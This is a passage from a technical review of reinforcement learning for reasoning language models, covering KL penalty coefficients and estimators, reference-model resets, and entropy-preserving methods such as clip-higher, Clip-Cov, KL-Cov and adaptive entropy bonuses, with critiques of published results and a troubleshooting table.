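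If the aim is pass@1, β = 0 is a reasonable default for a fairly short run with fresh samples and a sound verifier. A small penalty is easier to justify for a long run from an already fine-tuned model, or when generation lags behind training. Pass@k still needs to be tracked in either case.

### Coefficients in published runs

Coefficients for reasoning models are mostly much smaller than those for RLHF:

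| Run | Date | β | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* | 2023 | 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 | Starting model |
| Kirk and colleagues, RLHF for summaries | 2023 | 0.05 | SFT model |
| *DeepSeekMath* | 2024 | 0.04 | SFT model, with updates in an iterative variant |
| *DAPO* | March 2025 | 0 | None |
| *Scaling Up RL* | July 2025 | 0.0001 | Reset several times |
| Olmo 3, stage with verifiable rewards | 2025 | 0 | None |
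| Shah and colleagues, asynchronous runs | December 2025 | 0.005 | Starting model |
| *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* | 2026 | 0 | None |

*DeepSeek-R1* also kept GRPO's penalty, and *Target Policy Optimization* used a coefficient of 0.001 for its language-model runs on GSM8K.

These values are hard to compare across rows. A reward model's scores have no natural scale, and doubling all of them has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. GRPO changes the scale again by dividing by the standard deviation. How a run estimates the divergence can matter even more than the nominal coefficient, so copying β from another run without its estimator and reward scale is unlikely to reproduce the same penalty.

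### What a reference reset does

A reference reset replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy. The measured divergence drops to zero, and the penalty then applies only to further changes.

Suppose each stage of training reaches its optimum before the next reset. Each stage multiplies the previous distribution by exp(R/β), so after n stages

π_n(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(nR(y)/β)

where π_ref is the original reference model. This is the optimum of a single run with coefficient β/n. In the four-answer example with β = 0.5, accuracy would be 76% after one stage, 96% after two and 99.99% after five. The two right answers would keep their original odds of nine to one throughout, because their rewards are equal.

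Real runs don't preserve those odds exactly. Suppose the update rule and sampling noise triple the odds in favour of the common answer during each stage. Before the first reset, the penalty pulls the odds from 27 to 1 back towards 9 to 1. After that reset, it pulls them towards 27 to 1 instead. After the third reset, the target is 243 to 1, so the penalty now helps to preserve a narrowing in which the rare answer's share of the right answers has fallen from 10% to 0.4%.

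The full-support guarantee also becomes relative to the new reference model, which still gives every response some probability. In one stage, the optimum can reduce a response's probability by at most a factor of e^(ΔR/β), where ΔR is the range of the rewards. After n stages, this limit grows to e^(nΔR/β), and it holds only if every stage reaches its optimum.

Any run with resets should therefore log its divergence from the original model as well as from the current reference. The second figure can be low just after a reset even if the model has lost most of its variety. Scoring a fixed set of the original model's correct responses after each stage would also show which ones the trained model is becoming less likely to produce.

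*Scaling Up RL* used a sequence of eight runs, resetting the reference model when validation scores fell or stopped improving, sometimes alongside a sudden rise in KL divergence. When the developers extended the first run without a reset, its score on Codeforces programming problems fell sharply. Run 2 began with a reset but otherwise used the same settings, and validation scores kept improving.

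This is evidence that the combined procedure can rescue a run, but it doesn't isolate the effect of changing the reference model. Each reset also reinitialised the optimiser, including its running averages of past gradients. Later runs also used additional training data, a penalty for responses that failed to end properly, twice as many responses per prompt and a longer context. Resetting the reference model and the optimiser separately from the same checkpoint would show which reset matters.

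The Nvidia report explains the benefit by saying that the KL term can come to dominate the loss and shrink policy updates. This could happen, but comparing the gradient norms of the KL and reward terms is a better test than looking at the value of the loss. Advantages within a GRPO group average to zero, so the reward term can be close to zero even when its gradient is large.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared reference resets with a schedule that kept the original reference model and used a KL coefficient of β/i in stage i. In theory, both methods have the same optimum at every stage. Resets did best, followed by the schedule and then a fixed β. The paper attributes the advantage of resets to keeping the policy near good responses found in the previous stage. Because the two methods share an optimum, the difference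 also implies that at least one of them did not reach it. The paper also found that training for longer between resets gave a better trade-off between divergence and reward on a more trusted measure, but took more compute.

### Three estimators of the divergence

Training code estimates the KL divergence from the sampled tokens. For each one, let r be the reference model's probability divided by the policy's:

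r = π_ref(token | c) / π(token | c)

The three common estimators are

- K1 = −log r
- K2 = ½ (log r)²
- K3 = r − 1 − log r

K1 comes directly from the definition of KL divergence, and its average over the policy's samples is exactly the divergence, but single values vary a lot and can be negative. K3 adds r − 1 to K1. This term averages to zero, so K3 has the same average as K1, but it is never negative and usually varies less. K2 is slightly wrong on average but accurate when the two models are similar.

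Training uses the gradient of the divergence, though, and *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that an estimator whose value is correct on average can still give the wrong gradient. The divergence is Σ π log(π/π_ref), so it depends on the policy both through the logarithm and through how often each token appears. Automatic differentiation treats the sampled tokens as fixed, so it captures how the estimate changes for those tokens but misses how changing the policy would change which tokens get sampled.

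GRPO puts the penalty in the loss, which captures only the first effect. PPO puts it in the reward, where the training code treats the estimate as a fixed number and makes tokens with a high penalty less likely, so it captures only the second. Whether one effect is enough depends on the estimator.

Take a policy that gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the reference model gives each 0.5. The true divergence is 0.193 nats, and its gradient with respect to the first token's logit is 0.222. A positive gradient means that reducing the penalty lowers this logit, which moves the policy back towards the reference model. Averaging over both tokens gives:

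| Estimator | Average value | Average gradient in the loss | Average gradient in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.222 |
| K2 | 0.172 | 0.222 | −0.049 |
| K3 | 0.193 | 0.300 | −0.078 |

K1 works as intended in the reward, but in the loss it has no average effect and only adds noise, whatever the value of β. K2's average value is not the KL divergence, but its gradient in the loss is correct. K3 in the loss pulls the policy towards the reference model with the wrong strength, and in the reward it pushes the policy further away. Using K3 in both places gives the correct gradient, 0.300 − 0.078 = 0.222.

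Tang and Munos show that an estimator's average value does not determine its gradient by multiplying the r − 1 part of K3 by a number λ. For any λ, the average value is still exactly the divergence, but the gradient in the loss is λ times as large. Setting λ to 2 would double the penalty without changing its average value on a training dashboard, and setting it to 0 would remove the penalty.

### GRPO's usual penalty and the forward KL

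In the example, K3's gradient in the loss is 0.8 − 0.5, the policy's probability minus the reference model's. This equals the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), which Tang and Munos call the reverse KL. GRPO usually uses K3 in the loss, so for a single token it effectively penalises the forward KL while reporting the reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref).

Tang and Munos ran a small simulation in which they could calculate the optimum under both penalties. With K3 in the loss, the policy converged to the forward-KL optimum instead of the usual one. With a correct gradient, it approached the usual optimum, and got closer as they used more samples per update.

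For single-token responses, the earlier comparison of the two KL directions therefore also applies to GRPO's usual penalty versus the one in its stated objective.

Forward KL appears to be better at keeping rare answers. Suppose two right answers each have a reference probability of 0.5, and the policy's probability for one of them has fallen to 0.0001. If each answer has its own logit, forward KL pulls on the log-odds with an average strength of about β, which doesn't fade as the answer gets rarer. The pull from reverse KL does fade, and here it is only about 0.002β.

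Almost all of the forward-KL pull comes when the policy samples the rare answer, which happens once in 10,000 tries. The correction is then very large, because r is 5,000. If the prompt comes up 30 times with 16 responses each, there is a 95% chance that the policy never samples the rare answer, in which case almost none of the pull acts. K3 can therefore help keep answers that are still fairly common, but it isn't reliable for recovering those that have nearly disappeared.

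K3 in the loss weights each sampled token by β(r − 1), where r is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. At Nvidia's coefficient of β = 0.0001, this weight matches a typical advantage of around 1 only when the policy has made a token about 10,000 times less likely than in the reference model. If the policy has made the token more likely, the weight can't exceed 0.0001 in size. The penalty is therefore almost absent for most tokens but can be strong for a few very unlikely ones, which may contribute to the occasional spikes in measured KL.

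When the policy is close to the reference model, r is near 1 and r − 1 is close to log r, so K3 in the loss gives nearly the same gradient as K2. The estimators differ most late in training, after the policy has moved far from the reference model.

### Results with language models

Shah and colleagues tested K1 and K3, but not K2, in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, with one update per batch, five responses per prompt and coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

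| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at some coefficients |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every coefficient |
| K3 in the loss | Close to forward KL | Stable |

K1 in the loss should have the same effect as no penalty, apart from the noise it adds. Where training stayed stable, Qwen performed much as it had at β = 0. The noise destabilised Llama more, and its training stayed stable only at β = 0.1. The collapse with K3 in the reward fits the two-token example, where the average gradient had the wrong sign, although Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse more generally to high bias and variance.

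Both stable versions trained for 250 steps. The researchers then tested them on two sets of mathematics problems and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology, averaging 32 responses per question over three random seeds. At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward had these average advantages over K3 in the loss:

| Model | Mathematics | Sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

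These improvements are relative, so a rise from 40% to 42.5% accuracy would count as 6.25%. Both models improved, but Qwen gained most outside mathematics and Llama gained most within it, so there is no clear evidence that the correct gradient particularly helps generalisation.

The researchers also trained Qwen for 150 steps at β = 0.1 with the KL estimate in both the reward and the loss, which gives a correct gradient for either estimator. Both K1 and K3 did better in this setup than K3 in the loss alone. K1 in the reward alone did best on mathematics, while K3 in both positions did best on the other subjects. K3's improvement once it had the missing gradient term strengthens the case that the gradient matters.

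However, the comparisons use the same β for each version, and the same β can produce penalties of different strengths. Larger coefficients consistently lowered accuracy, so a version with a weaker effective penalty would look better at any given β. It would be fairer to compare each version at its own best coefficient, or all versions at the same final divergence.

The entropy results suggest that penalty strength may have played a part. K1 in the reward, the more accurate version, gave lower entropy than K3 in the loss, while K3 kept the forward KL lower, as its gradient would predict. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that these measurements don't explain the difference in performance. They didn't report pass@k at large k or count solutions, so someone who wants to preserve variety can't assume the more accurate version is the better choice.

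The asynchronous runs gave similar results. Qwen3 on Countdown and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics both trained stably with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, and unstably with the other two versions. K1 in the reward again did better in the final evaluation. Its gradient is no longer exactly correct here, because the samples come from an older policy. The same is true after the first update in any run that makes several updates per batch.

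### From single tokens to whole responses

The formula for the regularised optimum uses the KL divergence between distributions over whole responses. Most GRPO code calculates a separate penalty for each token and differentiates each one with the preceding text held fixed. Tang and Munos show that this gives at best part of the gradient of the whole-response divergence, even if the gradient for each token is correct.

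A penalty on separate tokens ignores how each token affects the divergence of later text. Suppose a solution can open in two ways. After the first opening, the policy's text diverges from the reference model by 20 nats, and after the second it doesn't diverge at all. At β = 0.01, the full objective treats the first opening as if it earned 0.2 less reward. The per-token penalty changes the text after the first opening, but doesn't discourage the policy from choosing that opening. This matters because most of the change in Zhou and Li's Countdown experiments was in how solutions began.

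Using K3 in the loss departs even further from the stated objective. It applies a forward KL at each token, but the preceding text comes from the policy, whereas a true forward KL would use text from the reference model. Tang and Munos conclude that the result isn't a partial gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses. The forward-KL formula is therefore exact for a single token but only roughly describes what GRPO does over a long response.

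When responses are sampled from the current policy, the gradient of the KL penalty can be estimated without bias. Each token's penalty is β times the sum of log(π/π_ref) from that token to the end of the response. The sum can leave out earlier tokens because their terms contribute nothing to the expected gradient.

This sum can discourage long responses, and *DeepSeek-R1* criticises PPO's version for that reason. But this effect is part of the correct gradient, because the stated objective favours shorter responses if longer ones diverge more. Removing the effect requires a different objective, and the usual formula then no longer describes the target. The effect also limits how far the results of Shah and colleagues apply to long reasoning, because their mathematics runs allowed only 1,024 tokens per response.

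Putting the penalty in the reward creates another problem for standard GRPO. Suppose all eight responses to a prompt are correct, and four of them diverge from the reference model by 10 nats more than the others. At β = 0.001, the penalty lowers the rewards of those four by only 0.01 more. The standard deviation is 0.005, so after GRPO normalises the rewards, the four responses closer to the reference get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1. The advantages would be the same if β were ten times smaller. On these prompts, a penalty with a tiny coefficient becomes as strong as the reward for a correct answer.

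Shah and colleagues avoided this by using algorithms that subtract an average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Someone who copies their K1 setting into ordinary GRPO should either drop the division or calculate the standard deviation from the verifier's rewards alone. Discarding prompts where every response is correct removes the most extreme cases.

In verl, a widely used training library, the K1 setting requires `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"`. In OpenRLHF, it requires choosing `k1` as the estimator and leaving the KL loss option off.

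A run described as "GRPO with β = 0.001" may therefore not be optimising the objective whose optimum people quote for that β. The estimator may be closer to a forward KL, the penalty at each token may not account for later tokens, and dividing rewards by their standard deviation may change the penalty's relative strength from prompt to prompt. If the reference model has been reset, the formula for the optimum must use the new reference model's probabilities. The trained policy could then differ from the textbook optimum because of the implementation, even if optimisation is working well.

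A short training run can catch the worst errors in the KL penalty. The policy starts from a checkpoint some distance from the reference model, every reward is set to zero, and training runs for a few steps with a large β and no division by the standard deviation. The divergence should fall steadily. With K1 in the loss it will drift, and with K3 in the reward it may rise. K3 in the loss will pass the test, because both directions of KL are zero when the two models match. Telling it apart from the intended penalty requires checking the code or running a small example with unequal rewards.

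## Keeping entropy up by changing the update rule

A KL penalty does little to stop entropy from falling at the coefficients typical of reasoning runs, and many runs leave it out. Most other remedies change the update itself. An entropy bonus pushes token distributions to be flatter. Wider clipping limits allow updates that standard clipping blocks, and token-selective methods weaken the updates on a tiny share of tokens.

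### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus subtracts α times the mean token entropy from the training loss, so a flatter distribution has a lower loss. In the earlier sweep by Cui and colleagues, only one of the four values of α, 0.005, held entropy steady, and even that run was no more accurate than their other baselines.

The size of the vocabulary helps explain why the usable range is so narrow. Entropy depends on how many tokens share the probability, whether or not they make sense. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.99. If a single sensible alternative holds the remaining 0.01, the entropy at that position is 0.06 nats. If 50,000 tokens share the 0.01 equally, the entropy is 0.16 nats. The bonus is therefore almost three times as large for a policy that spreads the remaining probability over nonsense.

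The gradient of the entropy bonus has the same bias. The bonus changes each token's logit in proportion to −π(log π + H), which is positive for every token with a probability below e^(−H). It therefore raises the logits of all unlikely tokens, including those that would ruin the response.

Reward normally keeps the probability of these tokens low, but it can rise sharply as the entropy bonus grows. Suppose the best token at a position has an advantage that is Δ higher than that of each of 150,000 others. With a bonus of weight α, the optimal distribution at that position gives each of the others e^(−Δ/α) times the probability of the best token. If Δ is 0.1 and α is 0.005, the 150,000 others together get about 0.03% of the probability. At α = 0.01, they get 87%. A real run may never reach this optimum, but the example shows how doubling α could make entropy explode in a run that was stable.

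Once nonsense tokens appear, more responses fail. Hao and colleagues point out that a policy with very high entropy rarely produces the successful responses it needs to learn from. If every response to a prompt fails, GRPO gives them all zero advantage, and the only gradient on that prompt comes from the entropy bonus.

Xu and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with α = 0.01. After about 400 steps, entropy grew out of control and responses became much longer. At its best checkpoint, the run averaged 47.8% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5% for ordinary GRPO. But despite the extra entropy, it solved fewer AIME 2024 problems by repeated sampling, with a pass@32 of 50.1% compared with 59.8% for GRPO.

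### Adjusting the bonus during training

A fixed coefficient can't adjust when entropy starts to drift. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025; later published in the Findings of ACL 2026) proposes a controller called Adaptive Entropy Regularization (AER). AER sets a target at a fraction of the policy's entropy at the first training step, 40% by default. After each step, it raises a global coefficient α by a fixed amount if entropy is below the target, and lowers α by the same amount if entropy is above it, but never below zero.

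AER also gives larger bonuses to harder prompts. If a share g of the responses to a prompt is correct, the prompt's coefficient is

α × max(0, 0.2 − g) / 0.2

In Zhang and colleagues' rule, with eight responses per prompt, a prompt with no correct response gets the full entropy bonus coefficient, a prompt with one gets 37.5% of it, and all other prompts get no bonus. They designed this rule after testing fixed coefficients on Qwen3-4B-Base. Larger coefficients raised accuracy when they trained on competition problems and lowered it when they trained on the easier GSM8K problems. At a coefficient of 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly with both training sets.

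On Qwen3-8B-Base, AER reached an average pass@1 of 55.4% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.0% for ordinary GRPO and 48.8% for GRPO with a tuned fixed bonus. Using only the difficulty rule or only the adaptive coefficient gave between 53% and 54%, so either one alone is enough for most of the improvement.

The best variant in the sweep scored 55.8% and gave the bonus only to prompts with no correct response. GRPO has no reward gradient on those prompts for the bonus to oppose directly. The difference from 55.4% is small, but it suggests that a bonus does the least harm where there is no reward gradient.

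*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* uses a controller with a higher target, the full starting entropy. Its method, REPO, takes each token's log-probability relative to the average at that position and subtracts a multiple of it from the token's advantage. The controller doubles the multiple when entropy is below the target and halves it when entropy is above. One variant has the same average gradient as an entropy bonus, so it should also have the same average pull towards unlikely tokens. It needs only the sampled token's log-probability, which saves the memory that an exact bonus needs for the whole vocabulary.

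Adaptive coefficients don't determine where in a response the extra entropy should go. A bonus on every token mostly varies the wording, because most tokens don't affect the choice of method. *PAEC* (2026) therefore allocates an entropy budget to chosen positions in a reasoning response, on the grounds that only a few decisions may determine which solution follows. Zhou and Li's Countdown results support the general idea, since most of the change in their models was in how solutions began. Such positions are hard to identify in ordinary text, where high entropy can just as easily reflect a choice between synonyms.

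*ACPO* (2026) also replaces entropy over the full vocabulary with a local approximation. Its updates emphasise uncertain tokens in responses with positive advantages and penalise overconfident tokens in the other responses.

### Raising the upper clipping limit

In *DAPO*'s earlier example, the usual limit of 0.2 lets a token with probability 0.01 rise only to 0.012 but effectively doesn't restrict a token at 0.9. *DAPO* reports the same pattern in its training runs, where the tokens that reached the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

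Clip-higher raises the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.2. A token with probability 0.01 can then reach 0.0128 in one batch instead of 0.012, and this small difference compounds. If the token rose exactly to its limit in every batch, it would take 22 batches to go from 0.01 to above 0.5 with the old limit and 16 with the new one.

In *DAPO*'s ablation, which added one technique at a time, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 36% to 38% when clip-higher was added. Each score averages 32 samples for each of 30 problems, so sampling noise alone can give the difference a standard error of up to 2.3 points. The gain is therefore weak evidence that clip-higher improves accuracy, though *DAPO*'s entropy curves are more convincing evidence that it raises entropy.

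The best limit may depend on the task. *Learning on the Job* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on Codeforces programming problems. With a limit of 0.2, entropy fell steadily and test accuracy was poor. A limit of 0.28 prevented the collapse, and 0.32 did better still in preliminary runs.

### Why the two limits have opposite effects

In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave responses random rewards to separate the effect of clipping from the effect of learning. With random rewards, likely tokens have no higher advantage on average than unlikely ones, so updates without clipping would leave entropy roughly unchanged. Entropy in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct still fell when both clipping limits were 0.2, because the upper limit lowered entropy more than the lower limit raised it.

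The upper clipping limit tends to lower entropy and the lower limit tends to raise it, because language models usually concentrate their probability on one token. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the most likely token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. The probability of such a token can't rise by 20%, which is the upper limit, so that limit affects only unlikely tokens. It stops them from gaining probability, which would have raised entropy. The lower limit mostly stops unlikely tokens from losing probability, which would have reduced entropy. In a model with random initial weights, whose distributions are close to uniform, clipping had no consistent effect on entropy.

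The theory assumes separate logits and plain gradient steps, so Park and colleagues also tested it on a real network with AdamW. After one ordinary update, they made four identical copies of the model, optimiser state and batch, and varied only the clipping in the next update. Clipping at the lower limit raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006 nats, and clipping at the upper limit lowered it by about 0.0015. This is strong evidence about the effect of clipping on a single update.

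They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with true rewards, three times for each setting. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Clipping | Mean accuracy | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 38.0 ± 1.0% | 53.5 ± 2.7% |
| No upper limit | 38.2 ± 3.1% | 58.5 ± 2.6% |
| No lower limit | 35.6 ± 1.8% | 50.2 ± 4.7% |

Removing the upper limit improved pass@32 but not mean accuracy. The five-point difference is suggestive but not conclusive, because there were only three runs per setting. Removing the limit also made the runs less consistent. The standard deviation of pass@32 on MATH-500 was over 11 points, compared with 1.2 for the baseline.

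*DAPO* leaves the lower limit unchanged in clip-higher out of concern that relaxing it would push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero. Park and colleagues' results support this. Tightening the lower limit should help keep entropy up, but the size of the effect is hard to predict. When Hao and colleagues reduced it from 0.2 to 0.1, entropy rose throughout training. Jin and colleagues reduced it to 0.12, and entropy still fell far below its starting value.

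Both limits are relative to a token's probability, but they can vary between tokens. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) makes them wider for unlikely tokens and narrower for likely ones. For unlikely tokens, a wide upper limit raises entropy but a wide lower limit reduces it, so the two limits need to be set separately.

### When changing the limits fails

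Clip-higher has no effect when each batch is used for only one update, because every probability ratio between the new and old policies is exactly 1. Cui and colleagues found that, with several updates per batch, it improved accuracy early in training but later made training unstable, and accuracy fell.

Rounding errors can also change the effect of a clipping limit. Many training systems store log-probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. A token with a probability of 0.01 has a log-probability of −4.6, which bfloat16 stores only to the nearest 0.03. The ratio reaches the upper limit of 1.2 when the log-probability rises by only 0.18. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* proves that rounding makes the measured ratio slightly too high on average. In its experiments, tokens reached the upper limit more often and the lower limit less often, which is the opposite of the effect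 of clip-higher.

The average bias is about 0.01% for a token with probability 0.01 if rounding errors are independent, so it is unlikely to explain much by itself. Errors in individual ratios can be much larger. When the researchers calculated ratios at full precision and switched training to float16, a more precise 16-bit format, entropy in a *DAPO* run rose rapidly instead of collapsing, though the experiment doesn't show which change mattered more. A clipping limit that worked before a precision fix may therefore be too high afterwards.

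The same paper proposes ADAPO, which adjusts the upper limit during training. The limit starts at 0.28, rises by 5% when entropy is below its initial value and falls by 5% when entropy is above it, staying between 0.2 and 0.32. ADAPO held entropy steady and scored higher than DAPO. It is more cautious than a fixed high limit, but it still needs several updates per batch to work.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

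Cui and colleagues' two methods restrict updates on the tokens that, by the covariance theorem, should contribute most to the fall in entropy. Both start with the token score described earlier, which is the product of how far a token's log-probability and its advantage each deviate from their batch averages.

Clip-Cov finds tokens with scores between 1 and 5 and removes a random sample of them, equal to 0.02% of all tokens in the batch, from the gradient. KL-Cov ranks all tokens by score and takes the top 0.2% for a 7B model or 0.02% for a 32B model. It then penalises any change in their probabilities since sampling, with a penalty weight of 1.

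Each training batch had 2,048 responses. If the average response was 1,000 tokens long, Clip-Cov removed about 400 of two million tokens, and KL-Cov penalised about 4,000 in the 7B run. Penalising these few tokens was enough for KL-Cov to produce the tenfold difference in entropy mentioned earlier.

The earlier calculation showed that the highest scores come mostly from rare tokens in failed responses. Both methods therefore probably work largely by stopping updates on failed responses from making unlikely tokens even rarer, although the theorem suggests that they hold back likely tokens in successful responses. Clip-higher instead lets unlikely tokens gain more from successful responses.

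Unlike ordinary GRPO, KL-Cov's published code applies no standard clipping to any token. Removing the upper clipping limit raises entropy by itself, so the comparison with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. An additional GRPO baseline without clipping would have helped. The penalty does contribute, since a larger coefficient produced higher entropy.

In a run with one update per batch, KL-Cov's penalty has no effect because the token probabilities haven't changed since sampling. Clip-Cov can still work because it removes tokens from the gradient regardless of their probability ratios.

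Cui and colleagues tested both methods on seven mathematics benchmarks, with eight updates per batch:

| Method | 7B: reported average | 7B: plain mean | 32B: reported average | 32B: plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 39.1 | 45.8 | 45.2 |
| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 39.8 | 47.2 | 46.5 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 41.7 | 50.3 | 50.6 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 41.1 | 52.2 | 51.6 |

The reported averages don't match the plain means of the seven scores. At 7B, the choice of average changes which of the two methods comes first, so the result gives no reason to prefer either. At 32B, both score well above GRPO on either average. KL-Cov's largest gains were on AIME, where it raised accuracy from 21.8% to 36.8% on the 2024 problems and from 16.2% to 30.8% on the 2025 problems. Clip-higher did almost as well on the 2024 problems, at 35.6%, but its score on MATH-500 fell from 84.2% to 77.2%. The table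 doesn't report variation between repeated runs.

For anyone who wants to try KL-Cov, verl's *Recipe* (2025) provides training scripts for both model sizes.

### Successors and independent comparisons

On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization (OPEFO), from Xu and colleagues, adjusts all tokens instead of a selected few. For each token, it estimates how much the update will raise or lower entropy. It adds up the rises, P, and the falls, N, and calculates

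λ = (N − P) / (N + P)

The method then multiplies the updates on entropy-raising tokens by 1 + λ and those on entropy-lowering tokens by 1 − λ. If the entropy increases total 1 and the decreases total 3, λ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5. The estimated net change in entropy is then zero, even with one update per batch.

The correction was surprisingly small. Over the whole run, λ averaged 0.001, which means the falls and the rises differed by about 0.2%. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of a severe imbalance, except perhaps at the start of training. Keeping λ fixed at 0.001 gave 49.8% accuracy, slightly below the 50.1% of GRPO with one update per batch. The paper's ablation shows an improvement only because its baseline row repeats the 45.5% of ordinary GRPO. The adaptive version reached 52.4%, so any benefit must come from the changes in λ.

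*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) builds more directly on Cui and colleagues' work. It applies a KL penalty to low-entropy tokens, with a stronger penalty on those with high covariance.

Xu's and Zhang's groups each reran the main methods on mathematics benchmarks. The scores below are average accuracies, with two of Xu and colleagues' averages recalculated because the printed values don't match the individual scores:

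| Method | Xu: Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Xu: Qwen3-4B | Zhang: Qwen3-4B | Zhang: Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.5 | 44.8 | 43.9 | 46.0 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 50.1 | 50.1 | – | – |
| Clip-higher | 49.8 | 49.1 | 45.3 | 51.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 50.7 | 50.3 (recalculated) | 50.1 | 55.0 |
| KL-Cov | 50.5 | 50.3 (recalculated) | 45.6 | 48.4 |
| The group's own method | 52.4 (OPEFO) | 51.9 (OPEFO) | 51.1 (AER) | 55.4 (AER) |

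Each group's own method scored highest, by 0.4 to 1.7 points. These margins are too small to establish a ranking, especially as researchers usually know best how to tune their own method. Xu and colleagues also chose each method's checkpoint by its average score on the test benchmarks, which inflates all of their results.

Clip-Cov did well in both groups' experiments. KL-Cov was clearly the best method in Cui and colleagues' 32B experiment, but it scored 4.5 and 6.6 points below Clip-Cov in Zhang and colleagues' runs. A result from one model and training set is therefore a poor basis for choosing between the two.

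The entropy of GRPO with one update per batch collapsed almost as fast as that of ordinary GRPO, but its accuracy was close to that of the best methods designed to prevent collapse. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the one-update run used a higher learning rate. Still, much of the apparent benefit of higher entropy might come from correcting problems caused by making several updates per batch.

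### Whether there is a best entropy level

Higher entropy can be useful, but it isn't the goal of training. The experiments by Cui's and Jin's groups, described earlier, showed no clear link between the entropy a method maintains and its accuracy. Cui and colleagues leave open whether an optimal entropy level exists.

The strongest evidence for a preferred entropy level comes from experiments that vary the target within a single method. In Zhang and colleagues' sweep, AER did best with a target of 40% of the starting entropy and nearly as well at 50% or 60%. Accuracy was lower at 30% and below, and above 80%. Hao and colleagues also found that accuracy was worse when entropy collapsed or exploded. These results support avoiding the extremes, but they don't establish 40% as a general rule because they come from a few Qwen models trained on mathematics.

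The best entropy level also depends on how the model will be used. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with 15 combinations of clipping limits. Entropy was strongly associated with pass@32 but not clearly with mean accuracy. Someone who will draw many responses and check them with a verifier therefore has more reason to preserve entropy than someone who will use one response.

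How a method raises entropy also matters. Removing the upper clipping limit raised pass@32 in Park and colleagues' experiments, while an entropy bonus lowered it in Xu and colleagues'. One plausible explanation is that the effect of clipping limits on an unlikely token depends on whether its response succeeded, whereas a bonus raises the token's probability regardless. If so, two runs with equal entropy could differ greatly in how many useful alternatives they keep.

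Preserving entropy may also help if training will continue on another task, a benefit that can't be measured after the first task alone. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen3-8B on either competition mathematics or an app-using agent task, then continued on the other. Averaged over three seeds, models first trained with GRPO did worse in the second stage than models first trained with *DAPO* or REPO.

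### How these targets differ from the KL-regularised optimum

None of these methods is designed to reach the KL-regularised optimum. Without a KL penalty, an entropy bonus favours equal probabilities for equally good answers, regardless of how likely they are under the reference model. Clipping limits and token-selective methods only change the path the policy takes while it learns to maximise reward, and don't define a preferred mix of correct answers.

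The earlier four-answer example shows how an entropy target can conflict with the optimum. The reference model has 1.19 nats of entropy, and the optimum at small β has 0.33 nats, with odds of nine to one between the two right answers. AER's default target would be 40% of the reference model's entropy, or 0.48 nats. A policy that always answers correctly could reach this only by changing the odds to about 4.5 to 1. Keeping the odds at nine to one would require giving wrong answers about 3% of the time.

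A target equal to the full starting entropy also conflicts with accuracy. A policy that gives only the two right answers has at most 0.69 nats of entropy, so a policy with 1.19 nats has to give wrong answers at least 20% of the time. The conflict is much smaller for long responses, where excluding wrong answers usually removes only a small share of the entropy. Even for long responses, reaching an entropy target doesn't show that the policy has kept the reference model's solutions.

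### Choosing a method by symptom

| Symptom | First thing to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy is low, but pass@k and solution coverage hold | Leave the update rule alone | Later training on another task may be harder |
| Entropy collapses with several updates per batch | Make fewer updates per batch, or raise the upper limit to 0.28 | Fewer updates may slow learning, and a high limit can cause a late rise in entropy |
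| Entropy collapses with one update per batch | Use Clip-Cov, OPEFO or an adaptive bonus | Changing the clipping limits or adding KL-Cov will have no effect |
| Clip-higher has little effect despite several updates | Calculate log-probabilities and ratios at full precision | The same limit may be too high after the fix |
| Entropy rises while accuracy falls and responses get longer | Remove any fixed bonus, then lower the upper limit | Collapse may return, so entropy needs close monitoring |
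| The model rarely solves hard prompts | Give an adaptive bonus only to those prompts | The bonus can add nonsense if no correct response is within reach |
| Pass@k or coverage falls while entropy holds | Change the reward or the target distribution | More entropy may only add variety in wording |

Numerical precision and the number of updates per batch are worth checking before adding a new method, because either can change the entropy curve without a new loss term. Of the remaining changes, raising the upper clipping limit is the easiest to undo. If that makes entropy unstable, Clip-Cov or an adaptive controller is a reasonable next step, with accuracy and pass@k measured on held-out problems at several checkpoints.

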